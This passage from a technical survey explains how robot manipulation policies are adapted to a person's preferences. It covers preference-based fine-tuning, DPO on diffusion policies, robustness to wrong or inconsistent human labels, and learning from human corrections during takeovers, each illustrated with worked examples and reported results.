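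Lowering β makes every shift easier, but it also magnifies the effect of errors in the reward model's score. If a behaviour's score is one point too high, the odds of that behaviour rise by a factor of 2.7 at β = 1 and 55 at β = 0.25.

In *FDPP*, Chen, Jha and colleagues (2025) saw this trade-off in simulation. They ran a pretrained diffusion policy and had a person compare 1,024 pairs of states for each preference. They trained a reward network on the answers, then adjusted the policy using reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The probability of a whole action chunk is hard to compute, so they penalised the change at each denoising step, which gives an upper bound on the total change.

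In one task, the robot pushed a T-shaped block to a target, and the new preference was to keep the pusher out of a corner of the workspace. A heavy penalty for departing from the pretrained policy left it almost unchanged, while a light one let it fit the new reward but made it much worse at pushing the block. At the penalty weight chosen, success fell from 98 to 90 per cent and the average attempt grew from 58 to 120 steps, partly because the pusher had to take a longer route. In a block-stacking task, the new preference was for a smaller offset between the blocks, which agreed with the task. The final offset fell from 3.9 to 0.9 cm, and success rose from 88 to 92 per cent.

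Even with a capable base policy, a few answers from a person may not be enough to adapt it. FDPP started with such a policy and still used 1,024 comparisons per preference, because its reward network had to learn what the person cared about from scratch.

### Training the policy on the answers

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, does without a separate reward network. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the solution above to express the score in terms of the two policies:

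$$R(\xi) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(\xi)}{\pi_0(\xi)} + \beta \ln Z$$

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores, so when both behaviours start from the same situation, the unknown Z cancels. The chance that a person prefers A to B becomes

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi(A)}{\pi_0(A)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(B)}{\pi_0(B)}\right)$$

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Training adjusts π until the person's actual answers are as probable as possible. For example, suppose it raises the left-hand route from 20 to 40 per cent and lowers the right-hand route from 80 to 60. With β = 1, the difference inside the brackets is 0.98, so the adapted policy implies a 73 per cent chance that the person prefers left. The policy and its implied reward change together.

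DPO also depends on which outputs the base policy can produce. The proof that DPO can represent any reward compatible with the Bradley–Terry model assumes that the base policy gives every possible output a probability above zero.

Its original tests used text, and applying it to robots requires some changes. *Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies* (Luu, Ton and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that sums the logarithms over all steps of each clip, with less weight on later steps. The labels come from software that measures progress against a few expert demonstrations, so no person has to provide them.

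Rho and colleagues had another difficulty when they tried DPO on diffusion policies as a comparison for PrefPI. Their version uses the error in removing noise from a movement as a substitute for its probability. DPO only trains for a gap between the preferred and rejected movements, so training could widen the gap by increasing the error on rejected movements without reducing it on preferred ones. They had to cap how much this counted toward the objective before training was stable enough to use.

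### Reaching behaviours the robot hardly ever shows

PrefPI got a real arm to carry a cube higher, which doesn't contradict the formula's rule that zero probability stays zero. Rho and colleagues describe the method as steering beyond the base policy's "effective support", which they define as all behaviours whose probability density is above a small threshold. Behaviours below the threshold are very unlikely, but their probability need not be zero.

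PrefPI reaches behaviours outside the robot's initial range by repeating rounds of feedback and training. Suppose a robot carries cubes at 9 to 12 cm and its owner wants 20. None of its attempts reach 20 cm, but she can choose those nearest 12. After training on these, the robot may sometimes reach 14, and she can choose again. In the formula, each round replaces π₀ with the latest policy, so the KL penalty no longer keeps the robot close to the policy it was delivered with. Three rounds with a score advantage of 3β each multiply the odds by about 8,100, enough to raise the probability of a one-in-a-thousand behaviour to 89 per cent.

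The method also multiplies the difference between the ordinary and preferred versions of the policy by five at each step of turning noise into movement. In a simplified example, if the ordinary version would lift the arm by 10 mm and the preferred version by 11 mm, the method lifts it by 15 mm. Rho and colleagues prove that, in an idealised version of the method, stronger steering never makes the result less preferred on average, but the proof doesn't cover whether the robot can still do the job.

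How well steering works seems to depend on how varied the base policy's behavior was. In one simulated task, the base policy's detour averaged 1.90 cm over 250 attempts, with a standard deviation of only 0.022 cm. Strong steering cut task success to roughly 30 per cent, while FDPP achieved a larger detour with more successes.

To test the effect of variety, Rho and colleagues trained two base policies on 100 generated demonstrations each, with lifting heights centred on 15 cm. The heights ranged from 12.5 to 17.5 cm for one policy and from 14 to 16 cm for the other. After steering, the more varied policy lifted a bowl to about 24 cm and succeeded over 85 per cent of the time, while the narrower one reached about 20 cm and succeeded about half the time. Both lifted the bowl higher than in their demonstrations, so the demonstrated range isn't a strict limit, but a robot trained on more variations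 can go further beyond it before it starts dropping things.

When the desired behaviour is already common, much simpler methods are enough. Rho and colleagues took policies that succeeded about half the time and labelled successful attempts as preferred over failures. Retraining on the successes worked about as well as PrefPI, and slightly better on two of the three tasks. On the tasks that called for unfamiliar behaviour, the same retraining had little effect.

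The 150 labelled attempts on the real arm came after much other training. The general-purpose policy, π0.5, never succeeded at the cube task until the researchers fine-tuned it on 100 demonstrations. Selecting the best 20 of 50 attempts can provide up to 45 bits of information, while a two-way comparison provides at most one, so 150 labels of this kind may provide more information than 150 comparisons.

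### Knowing the task without knowing the user

Heights and speeds vary continuously, so one attempt is usually slightly better than another. Many household preferences do not vary this way. *LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulated benchmark with 37 such preferences, including avoiding a certain object, picking up a mug by its handle, and using a coaster because the user likes to protect the table. The robot receives each preference as a written sentence and learns from demonstrations when it has to learn one. The benchmark therefore shows what training supplies, but not how many comparisons a person would have to answer.

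Li and colleagues score task success and preference satisfaction separately. Each attempt gets 0, ¼, ¾ or 1 for satisfaction, and always 0 if the task fails. Of the six pretrained policies they tested, π0.5 did best. It succeeded 97.6 per cent of the time when it had no preference to follow. With preferences about how to perform a skill, it completed every task but averaged only 25 per cent for satisfaction, equivalent to scoring ¼ on every attempt. When the preference changed which object or place was correct, success fell to 19 per cent. Measuring only task success would have missed the failure to follow preferences about skills.

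Fine-tuning on demonstrations of the preferences raised success to 85 per cent and satisfaction to 82. But when the same tasks and preferences appeared in a new layout, success fell to 37 per cent and satisfaction to 28. Demonstrations from more layouts helped more than additional demonstrations from the same ones. So did demonstrations of the same tasks without any preference, perhaps because they help the robot separate the preference from the room where it learned it.

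Training a policy on new preferences can also weaken its old skills. After Li and colleagues trained π0.5 on ordinary tasks and then on preferences, its success rate on ordinary tasks was 52 per cent. Training on both together kept that rate at 91 per cent, but the success rate on tasks with preferences about motion was 67 per cent, compared with 90 per cent after training on preferences alone.

Combining preferences was harder still. A policy that had learned two preferences separately satisfied both together in 25 per cent of attempts. Another policy had learned one preference alone and that preference combined with a second. When asked for only the second, it completed the task in 37.5 per cent of attempts but never satisfied the preference.

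When two preferences contradicted each other, satisfaction was 48 per cent, even though satisfying either one counted as success. When a preference contradicted the task, the robot followed the task in 33 per cent of attempts, the preference in 29 per cent, and neither in the rest. The benchmark doesn't test whether a robot would notice the conflict and ask. Its only evidence from people is a survey in which 15 participants rated the plausibility of the preferences at 8.35 out of 10 on average.

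In *Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation*, Hong, Peng and colleagues (2026) carried preferences over to new tasks more successfully, with a much smaller set of choices. They used five preferences with two options each: grasping an object high or low, releasing it high or low, passing close to an obstacle or wide of it, gripping from the side or the top, and placing things in the centre or a corner.

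The model first learns from labelled demonstrations of eight tasks per preference, both to follow a stated option and to recognise which option a demonstration shows. For a new task, it receives 100 demonstrations without preference labels. A frozen copy of the model labels them, and the policy then trains on the movements and these labels together. The labels were correct 96.4 per cent of the time.

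In simulation, the robot followed the request in 83.8 per cent of attempts, compared with 59.4 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning. Task success was similar, at 89 and 88 per cent. On a real arm, preferences learned from pick-and-place and air hockey carried over to pushing a bowl and playing billiards. The robot followed the request in 37 of 40 trials, compared with 21 after ordinary fine-tuning.

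A further test on two of the preferences shows that adaptation can easily erase what earlier training taught. Before training on the new task, the policy followed requests about placement 80 per cent of the time and requests about grasp height 88 per cent of the time. After fine-tuning on the demonstrations without labels, these rates fell to 52 and 50 per cent, about what the policy would achieve by ignoring the requests. Fine-tuning with the model's own labels gave 83 and 90 per cent. Fine-tuning on only ten demonstrations, all correctly labelled, gave 75 and 86 per cent.

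These results fit the idea that a few answers are enough once earlier training has narrowed the choice. If the robot could combine all five preferences freely, there would be 32 ways to do a task, and five well-chosen answers would identify the right one. Hong and colleagues tested only two preferences at once, and the robot followed both in 93.8 per cent of simulated attempts after training on demonstrations that included all four combinations. Narrowing the choice also limits what users can request, because the list of preferences is fixed and the demonstrations of the new task must already contain the behaviour. None of the five preferences lets a user ask for her mug to be handed over with the handle towards her, and answering more questions about grasp height won't add that option.

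## Wrong and inconsistent answers

Five answers can pick out one of 32 ways to do a task, but only if all five are right. If each has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong, a robot that treats them all as correct makes the right choice 33 per cent of the time. The harm a wrong answer does and the way to correct it depend on why the person gave it.

### Why answers go wrong

The simplest cause of a wrong answer is a slip, in which the owner presses the button for the clip she doesn't prefer. Asking again usually corrects it. Her answers may also change when the same question is repeated if the two clips are nearly tied. Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone comparing two clips whose total scores differ by 0.2 points picks the worse one 45 per cent of the time. Such mistakes are common but mild, because the chosen clip is only slightly worse.

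Repeating a question doesn't help if the person judges a clip mainly by how it ends. Suppose clip A earns 5 points in its first half and 2 in its second, while clip B earns 1 and then 4. Clip A is better, by 7 points to 5. But someone who gives the first half only a quarter of its proper weight scores them 3.25 and 4.25, and will choose B every time. The software then learns that a careless start doesn't matter if the robot finishes neatly.

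Skipping a question gives the robot no false information, but it does withhold information. If the owner skips every pair in which both clips end in spilled coffee, the robot never learns which spill was closer to what she wanted, and early in training nearly all of its attempts may end in spills.

A user's standards can also drift. After the robot nearly knocks over a lamp, its owner may want more clearance than she did last week. Her old answers were true when she gave them, but the software would now learn the wrong clearance from them. Discarding old answers would help here, but it would waste good evidence if her standard hadn't changed. The five kinds of user error simulated in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* don't include drift. Together, they change 16 or 28 per cent of the simulated users' labels, depending on the setting.

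Finally, two people can disagree without either being wrong. If half of a household wants the robot to pass the table on the left and the other half on the right, their pooled answers look random, even though each person is consistent.

### Error rates need a standard

Measured error rates for people range from 6 to 60 per cent, largely because researchers compared the answers with different things.

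The low figure comes from *Efficient Meta Reinforcement Learning for Preference-based Fast Adaptation* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2022). A person watched pairs of movements by simulated running robots, drawn on a flat map with an arrow showing the goal, and chose the one that better matched the arrow. The person answered wrongly 6.2 per cent of the time. The researchers assigned the goal, so this error rate includes slips and misjudged near-ties but not uncertainty about what the person wanted.

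*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) checked two sets of human comparisons from Adroit, a benchmark in which a simulated hand manipulates a pen, against the benchmark's hidden reward. In one set, 60 per cent of the labels contradicted the reward, and in the other 55 per cent.

Yang and colleagues call these labels exceptionally noisy. But carelessness alone can't explain a disagreement rate above 50 per cent, because someone who ignored the clips and tossed a coin would agree with the reward half the time. Chance could account for some of the excess if there were few labels. For example, 100 coin tosses give 60 or more heads about 3 per cent of the time. Otherwise, people must have been judging by something that tended to conflict with the reward, such as how well the hand was placed for its next move. The volunteers who preferred smoother clips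 to higher-scoring ones, even with the scores on the screen, were also using their own criterion.

The scores of the policies trained on the pen labels don't show whether the labels that contradicted the reward were slips or followed a consistent criterion. Measured by that same reward, which most of the labels contradicted, Yang and colleagues' method scored 70 and 89 on the two datasets. Another method scored 76 and 75, and a third only 5 and 14. Perhaps the people's criterion led to good whole attempts even when it disagreed with the reward on short clips. Or perhaps the policies got most of their skill from the recordings, since training on the pen task also rewarded imitation of the recorded actions. Showing the same people the same pairs again could help distinguish slips from a consistent criterion, because slips would mostly change while answers based on a consistent criterion would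 stay the same.

Disagreement between people is an ambiguous measure of error. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz, 2025) cites work on language models in which labellers disagreed about 25 per cent of the time, and a realistic range for error rates of 5 to 38 per cent. If two people share one standard and each errs independently with probability ε, they disagree with probability 2ε(1 − ε), so 25 per cent disagreement would mean each is wrong about 15 per cent of the time. If they have different standards, the same disagreement could involve no errors.

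### How many more answers

When errors are independent and equally likely on every question, information theory gives the minimum cost. If a fraction ε of the answers are wrong, each answer carries at most

$$1 - H(\varepsilon), \qquad H(\varepsilon) = -\varepsilon \log_2 \varepsilon - (1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)$$

bits. H(ε) is the uncertainty about whether the answer is right, and it comes straight off the one bit that a perfect answer would provide. Choosing one behaviour from about a thousand takes ten bits, so dividing ten by the information per answer gives the average number of answers needed, even if every question is as good as possible.

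| Wrong answers | Bits per answer | Answers needed for ten bits | Chance that ten answers are all right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 10 | 100% |
| 6.2% | 0.66 | 15 | 53% |
| 20% | 0.28 | 36 | 11% |
| 30% | 0.12 | 84 | 3% |
| 40% | 0.03 | 344 | 0.6% |
| 50% | 0 | no number is enough | 0.1% |

Asking new questions that also test earlier answers is a more efficient way to correct errors than repeating each question and taking the majority answer. Repetition takes far more answers than the minimum needed. At a 20 per cent error rate, asking ten questions nine times each takes 90 answers and still leaves an 18 per cent chance that at least one majority is wrong.

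People are most likely to make mistakes on the last few questions, which are the hardest to answer, but mistakes there also do the least damage. In the cabinet example, where the owner's true rate was 1.13 seconds per centimetre, a wrong answer to the fifth question would put the estimate of her rate between 1.15 and 1.2 instead of between 1.1 and 1.15. A wrong answer to the first would put it below 0.8.

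### Twenty questions with a liar

Choosing questions when some answers may be false is an old problem. In the Rényi–Ulam game, one player thinks of something and the other tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions, knowing that a limited number of answers may be lies. Ren and colleagues treat the robot as the questioner and the person as the player who answers, sometimes falsely by mistake.

Ten yes-or-no questions can separate 1,024 candidates if none of the answers are lies. If up to two answers may be lies, each candidate could produce 56 different series of answers: one with no lies, ten with one lie and 45 with two. The questioner can be certain of the right candidate only if no two candidates could produce the same series. There are only 1,024 possible series, and 1,024 divided by 56 is a little over 18, so ten questions can separate at most 18 candidates. Separating all 1,024 would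 take at least 18 questions.

The same count shows which question to ask next. A candidate with n questions to come and e lies still allowed has a weight of

$$\sum_{\ell=0}^{e} \binom{n}{\ell}$$

which is the number of ways the remaining answers could turn out if that candidate were correct. The total over all candidates is called Berlekamp's volume. At the start, each candidate has a weight of 56. After the first answer, a candidate that agrees with it has a weight of 46, since there are nine questions left and still two possible lies. A candidate that contradicts the answer has used up one lie and has a weight of 10. After a third contradiction its weight is zero.

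With 16 candidates, the volume starts at 896. A question that splits them evenly leaves a volume of 448 whatever the answer. The best question minimizes the larger of the two possible volumes. When the volume reaches 1, only one candidate remains possible. An ordinary binary search would drop a candidate after one contradiction, but here the candidate stays possible with a reduced weight. Towards the end, that weight grows relative to the weight of a candidate with no contradictions. With three questions left, a candidate with one contradiction counts for 4 and one with none counts for 7.

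Ren and colleagues' method, ANOLE, converts a person's choice between two clips into an answer to a question like "Is the task among these eight?" It first trains a robot on many related tasks, each represented by a list of numbers that the policy takes as an input. It also trains a predictor that estimates, for any such list, which of two clips a person with that task in mind would prefer. Each comparison then divides the candidate tasks into those for which the predictor matched the person's answer and those for which it didn't. After ten comparisons, the robot adopts the candidate with the fewest mismatches. The policy can already act on any candidate, so it needs no further training.

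In tests on six simulated tasks, a program answered ten questions and gave the wrong answer 20 per cent of the time. ANOLE, set to tolerate two errors, outperformed ordinary binary search and random questions. Binary search did as well as ANOLE when all the answers were correct. Errors worsened the results of both methods, but ANOLE's much less. At a 20 per cent error rate, ten answers contain more than the two errors ANOLE tolerates about a third of the time. At the human error rate of 6.2 per cent, this would happen 2 per cent of the time.

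The human test went better than the simulated ones, but it was easy. It covered three tasks, with 200 answers for each. In two of them, the robot only had to find out whether to run forwards or backwards, and ten answers are plenty for that. The third allowed any direction, but a robot that runs a few degrees off still does most of what the person wanted, so it doesn't need to tell every candidate direction apart. ANOLE can also choose only among tasks like those in its training.

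### Outvoting a false answer

*RoDiF* (Vatsa, Xie and Jin, 2026) addresses the same problem for diffusion policies that can already do a task in several ways. It uses each answer to divide the space of possible policies into those that agree with the answer and those that don't. If every answer is correct, the right policy is among those that agree with all of them, but a single false answer permanently excludes it.

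In the cabinet example, suppose the owner mistakenly turns down 4 extra seconds for 5 cm more clearance on the first question. The software rules out rates of 0.8 seconds per cm or higher, and its next four questions offer the same clearance for 2, 3, 3.5 and 3.75 seconds. She truthfully accepts all four, which narrows the estimate to between 0.75 and 0.8, even though her true rate is higher.

Voting repairs this by keeping every candidate that agrees with enough of the answers. If the software allows for one error in five answers, it keeps every rate between 0.7 and 1.6, because those rates agree with at least four. This range includes the true rate of 1.13 again, but it is 0.9 wide instead of 0.05. Allowing for one error has undone most of the narrowing from the five answers, so the owner will have to answer more questions.

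RoDiF applies this idea to direct preference optimisation. Let Δᵢ be the score gap that the policy implies in favour of the winner in answer i. Ordinary training adds up −ln σ(Δᵢ) over the answers. The voting version, slightly simplified, minimises

$$-\ln \sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{N} \sigma(\Delta_i) - (1-\gamma)N\Big)$$

where N is the number of answers and γ is the share of them that may be wrong. Each answer casts a vote between 0 and 1, and once the votes pass the required total, there is little to gain from satisfying the rest.

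The two versions treat an apparent mistake very differently. If the policy disagrees with an answer by 4 points, the slope of the ordinary loss is 0.98, close to its maximum, so the answer strongly influences training. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that people almost never get such clear choices wrong. With voting, the slope is at most 0.018, so the answer has almost no influence. The drawback is that voting also gives little influence to correct answers that the policy strongly contradicts.

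Vatsa and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks, deliberately reversing some of the labels. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which the robot did the task in the preferred way.

| Task and preference | Before training | No labels reversed | 20% reversed | 30% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid obstacles, passing on the left | 20 | 88 | 86 | 84 |
| Push blocks to targets, red to red | 20 | 68 | 75 | 66 |
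| Sort blocks, red before blue | 23 | 38 | 34 | 33 |
| Align a box, pushing from inside | 82 | 90 | 89 | 86 |
| Stack blocks in the order red, blue, green | 26 | 52 | 43 | 41 |

Reversing 30 per cent of the labels reduced performance by only a few points in most tasks. Performance on sorting was weak even with perfect labels, so wrong answers weren't the main obstacle. Performance on stacking fell by about ten points, but it also varied by about that much between runs. In the alignment task, the robot mostly used the preferred method from the start but completed the task in no more than 12 per cent of attempts, before or after training.

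Ordinary direct preference optimisation did about as well as RoDiF when all the labels were correct, but fell behind as errors increased. In a comparison of RoDiF with three other methods on obstacle avoidance, SimPO fell from 43 to 9 per cent preferred behaviour when 20 per cent of the labels were reversed. CPO stayed at about 70 per cent throughout, which was as steady as RoDiF, but it never shifted the policy as far towards the preferred behaviour.

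Reversing 30 per cent of the labels at random produced errors that were easier to correct than a real person's would be. For obstacle avoidance, the researchers collected 20 attempts with the preferred behaviour and 20 without, paired each of the first group with each of the second to make 400 comparisons, and then reversed some at random. Each attempt appears in 20 comparisons, so even with 30 per cent reversed, the chance that most of a given attempt's comparisons are wrong is less than 2 per cent. If a person put an attempt in the wrong group, all 20 of its comparisons would be wrong.

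The same pairing affects the count of answers. Vatsa and colleagues report 76 per cent preferred behaviour in the pushing task from "10 winner-loser pairs", but the accompanying illustration shows ten good and ten bad attempts, which could be paired into 100 comparisons. The illustration also shows a different preference, green to green, so the 76 per cent isn't directly comparable with the 68 per cent in the table. Even for 100 comparisons, a person would only need to sort 20 attempts into two groups, which would be quick.

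For obstacle avoidance and pushing, the researchers also chose the tolerance γ knowing the error rate. They used 0 when no labels were reversed, 0.3 when 20 per cent were, and 0.4 when 30 per cent were. With 20 per cent reversed, the method worked when γ matched or slightly exceeded the true rate, but a value of 0.8 made it discard too much. For the other three tasks, they used 0.45 throughout, which is closer to what a manufacturer could do for an owner whose error rate is unknown.

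A robot cannot learn the preferred behaviour from answers that are mostly wrong. In a further test on pushing, the robot still learned the preferred behaviour when about 45 per cent of the labels were reversed, but learned the opposite behaviour when more than half were. If the people who labelled the pen clips had simply made mistakes, a robot trained on their answers should have learned the reverse of what they wanted.

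### Why the same error rate does more harm in some tasks

Errors also do more harm when the task leaves more unspecified. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) used simulated comparisons and labels of safe and unsafe behaviour to learn how dangerous different movements are. They measured the distance between the learned distribution of danger scores and the true one, where zero is a perfect match. The scales differ between tasks, so only the growth within each row of the table is meaningful.

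| Task | Method | No errors | 5% | 10% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal among obstacles | New method | 16.8 | 24.5 | 36.8 | 82.8 |
| Reach a goal among obstacles | Standard Bradley–Terry | 42.7 | 53.4 | 60.1 | 79.6 |
| Drive past a blocked road | New method | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 | 9.4 |
| Drive past a blocked road | Standard Bradley–Terry | 6.0 | 6.9 | 7.2 | 10.2 |

When 30 per cent of the answers were wrong, the new method's distance grew almost fivefold in the obstacle task and by about 60 per cent in the driving task. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to lane lines and safe distances between vehicles, which limit what a plausible danger score can look like. On an open floor, the answers have to supply more of that structure. The new method's large advantage in the obstacle task also disappeared at that error rate, so the method that does best with accurate answers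 may not be the best choice when people answer carelessly. These distances describe the learned scores, and the noise test doesn't show how many more collisions would follow.

In tests of actual behaviour, the effect of wrong answers also varies between tasks. When Yang and colleagues reversed scripted answers at random, a simulated two-legged walker's performance held steady until about 20 per cent of the answers were wrong, while a four-legged robot's performance fell more noticeably.

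Rajaram and colleagues reversed some of the labels people had given, adding to any mistakes already there. Their method breaks up the pairs, summarises all the winning clips together, and rewards the robot for movements that resemble the summary. A single mislabelled clip therefore has little effect on the summary when there are many clips. The method's performance was stable with up to 20 per cent added errors, whereas the performance of some other methods fell by as much as 73 per cent on particular datasets. With 40 per cent added errors, every method got worse.

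### When software gives the answers

Some researchers avoid having to ask a person by using an AI model to judge the clips, but the model also makes errors. *TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) gave images of two clips and a description of the task to Gemini-1.5-Flash, a small model from 2024 that newer ones have long overtaken. Its labels were wrong 36.4 per cent of the time for opening a drawer, and as much as 50 per cent of the time for hammering and pressing a button.

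Huang and colleagues filter the labels using three reward networks. Each network selects the 60 per cent of comparisons in a batch whose labels it fits most easily, on the assumption that wrong labels are harder to fit, and the next network trains on that selection. In a test where a script supplied the labels and 40 per cent were wrong, about 80 per cent of those that passed the filter were correct. Training each network on its own selection worked less well because the network tended to reinforce its own mistakes.

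The robot also received one to three expert demonstrations, which helped at least as much as filtering. With 40 per cent of scripted answers wrong, the standard method never learned to press the button. Filtering raised success to about 40 per cent, and adding a single demonstration raised it to about 90 per cent. On the drawer task with Gemini's labels, filtering plus demonstrations also reached about 90 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for the unfiltered labels alone. At error rates near 50 per cent, the method struggled even with demonstrations.

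This kind of filtering works best on random errors. If a model consistently misreads images from a certain camera angle, a network can learn those mistakes as easily as correct answers, and all three networks may pass them on as correct.

### Learning from people who disagree

None of these fixes is appropriate when the answers conflict because people want different things. A method that overrides errors by majority vote would also override the preferences of a minority. Training a separate policy for each person avoids this, but then each policy has only one person's answers to learn from.

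As a compromise, PREC, the method in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, sorts users into a few groups. It first learns to represent movements from everyone's recordings without labels, so wrong labels can't affect this stage. Each group then gets its own reward model. PREC assigns each user to the group whose model best explains their answers, retrains the models and repeats. When retraining a group's model, it gives full weight to members' answers and a small weight to everyone else's, which keeps the model for a group of two or three people from fitting their mistakes too closely.

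The tests used 30 simulated users who labelled single clips as good or bad. For a hopping robot, for instance, each user cared to a different degree about saving energy, staying upright and moving in a regular rhythm. With 50 labels per user, PREC found groups about as well as simpler methods when there were two groups. With five, it scored 0.54 out of 1 on a measure of how well separated the groups were, and the best alternative scored 0.27.

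Policies for three or five groups satisfied users better than a single shared policy or 30 individual ones. This was true for both the average user and the least satisfied 30 per cent, and largely held when the labels contained errors. The advantage over individual policies depends on having few answers per person, because with enough answers an individual policy should fit its user better than a group policy.

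Real people's preferences may also fall into groups. In the earlier tossing study, the rewards learned from ten people formed four groups. But PREC's designers choose the number of groups in advance, and a person with unusual tastes gets the policy closest to her preferences, even if that policy fits poorly. The software must also identify who gave each answer, which is easy in a study but harder for a robot in a shared kitchen.

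## What a human takeover tells the robot

Someone who takes over can show the robot a better movement, which she can't do by choosing between two poor ones. Suppose she steers an arm for a third of a second at 30 commands per second, and each command has six numbers for the hand's motion and one for the gripper. Those ten commands give the robot 70 numbers, whereas a comparison would have given it one bit.

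A person who takes over corrects the robot in a situation that the robot got itself into. Demonstrations come from people who do the task well, so they rarely show how to free a plug that has jammed half a millimetre to one side of its socket. A robot that jams the plug is in a situation its training didn't cover, and its next movement is likely to be even worse. A correction at that moment covers a situation that the demonstrations missed.

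### Copying, preferring and blaming

Suppose the robot is carrying a mug sideways towards a lamp, and its owner takes the controls and lifts the arm by 3 cm. The software can treat the lift as an instruction to lift by 3 cm in this position. It can also treat the lift as a comparison showing that lifting by 3 cm is better than continuing sideways, although lifting by 5 cm might be better still. Or it can ignore the lift and infer only that whatever the robot did just before was bad.

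HG-DAgger, the usual baseline in this research, adds the person's actions during a takeover to the training data and retrains the policy to copy them. *UniIntervene++* (2026) explains that another method, RLIF, instead treats the start of a takeover as a negative reward, so the person's actions don't have to be close to ideal.

*Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that trains a robot to copy desirable actions and avoid undesirable ones. The software labels the ten actions before each takeover as undesirable and all the others, including the person's correction, as desirable. Each action gets its own score, r, instead of being paired with an alternative, because a robot that has knocked something over can't go back and try a different action from the same position. As in direct preference optimisation,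 r is the logarithm of the ratio between the current policy's probability of choosing the action and a reference policy's. Here the reference is the policy at the start of the round.

Training raises σ(r − z₀) for desirable actions and σ(z₀ − r) for undesirable ones, where z₀ estimates how far the policy has moved overall. The function σ levels off at both ends, so pushing any single action to an extreme gains little. The method gives extra weight to the desirable actions the policy reproduces worst and the undesirable ones it still comes closest to repeating.

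In simulated tests, people corrected a robot arm during 50 attempts at each of four tasks. The policy succeeded 40.5 per cent of the time before adaptation, 39 per cent after copying the corrections, and 48 per cent with the new method. A real arm had to fit a square piece over a stick, and 20 corrected attempts raised its success rate from 65 to 85 per cent. With the stick in unfamiliar positions, success rose from 25 to 55 per cent. Each real-world figure comes from only 20 trials.

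The fixed window of ten actions before a takeover can label the wrong steps as undesirable. At the 20 actions per second used for the real arm's demonstrations, the window covers half a second. If the operator takes a second to notice a mistake and react, all ten "undesirable" actions come after the mistake, and the mistake itself is labeled desirable. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) models the delay by assuming that a person steps in only once the robot's accumulated error exceeds her tolerance. The more tolerant she is, the earlier the mistake may have occurred before she steps in. Even a well-timed window can contain good commands, so Xia and colleagues exclude the gripper from the undesirable label because it may have been correctly closed throughout.

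### Finding the noise behind a correction

*FlowDAgger* (Murray, Chen and colleagues, 2026) teaches a robot to copy the person's correction without changing the base policy. A flow-matching policy's starting noise determines its movement, so the software can work out which noise would have led the frozen policy to make the person's movement. A small network, the noise policy, learns to predict that noise from what the robot senses. The noise policy then supplies the starting noise in place of a random draw, and the base policy turns it into movement.

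The difficult part is running the base policy backwards. It produces a movement in ten steps, each of which has the form

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + \Delta t \, v(x_k, t_k, s)$$

where v is the direction that the network computes, s is what the robot senses and Δt is 0.1. To undo a step, the software needs the direction at x_k, which is the value it is trying to find. It therefore starts with a guess, computes the direction there, and uses the result as its next guess.

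For example, suppose the direction is always twice the current value, so one step changes 0.5 to 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.6. To recover 0.5 from 0.6, the software first uses 0.6 as its guess for the earlier value, which gives 0.6 − 0.1 × 1.2 = 0.48. Using 0.48 as the next guess gives 0.504, then 0.4992, and after five rounds the answer is within 0.0001 of 0.5. If the software had stopped at the first answer in each of the ten steps, the noise it found would reproduce only about two thirds of the person's movement.

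This accuracy affects how often the robot succeeds. On a simulated assembly task, the unadapted policy succeeded 64 per cent of the time. Training on noise from a single backward pass lowered the success rate to 59 per cent, while using five rounds per step raised it to 87 per cent.

Takeovers are rare, so a noise policy trained only on them would fit a few unusual moments and do poorly in the rest. To prevent this, half of each training batch comes from corrections and half from the noise that produced the robot's own successful attempts. Murray and colleagues tested the method on 12 simulated tasks with π0.5 as the base policy, and gave each method in the comparison 50 additional attempts or demonstrations per task.

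| Method | What it changes | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | nothing | 53% |
| DSRL | starting noise, by trial and error | 55% |
| Residual-DAgger | adds a learned correction to each action | 64% |
| LoRA-DAgger | a small set of added weights | 68% |
| Fine-tuning on demonstrations | the whole policy | 71% |
| FlowDAgger | starting noise, from corrections | 78% |

FlowDAgger gained 25 percentage points on average and did best on eight of the 12 tasks. Residual-DAgger and LoRA-DAgger also learned from corrections, so where the software applies the corrections seems to matter. However, a scripted expert supplied them in at least some of the simulated tests, and people are probably less consistent.

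The method was tested on real robots in eight tasks, with people making the corrections in 5 to 20 takeover episodes per task. Average success rose from 48 to 77 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for ordinary fine-tuning. The largest gain was in packing a toolbox, from 13 to 80 per cent after ten episodes. Plug insertion improved by only 12 percentage points after twenty episodes. Fine-tuning did slightly better than the method at stacking Jenga blocks and equally well at pushing a button.

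Freezing the base policy protected most, but not all, of its other skills. After adaptation to hammering, average success on five other simulated tasks fell from 96 to 88 per cent with FlowDAgger and to 2 per cent with full fine-tuning. Most of FlowDAgger's loss came from a pushing task, which fell from 96 to 56 per cent. The noise policy was now setting the starting noise for a task it hadn't been trained on.

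If a correction lies far outside what the base policy can do, FlowDAgger can recover only the closest movement within its range.

That restriction helps when the correction is crude. In one method, a person indicates only a rough direction, such as forward or down. *Improving Robotic Generalist Policies via Flow Reversal Steering* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how software converts this direction into a straight movement, runs it backwards through the policy in a single pass, and then runs the policy forwards again. The result keeps the general direction but is closer to what the policy would normally do, such as reaching down for a bowl. The reversal is inexact, which is useful here because the robot isn't meant to copy the straight line exactly.

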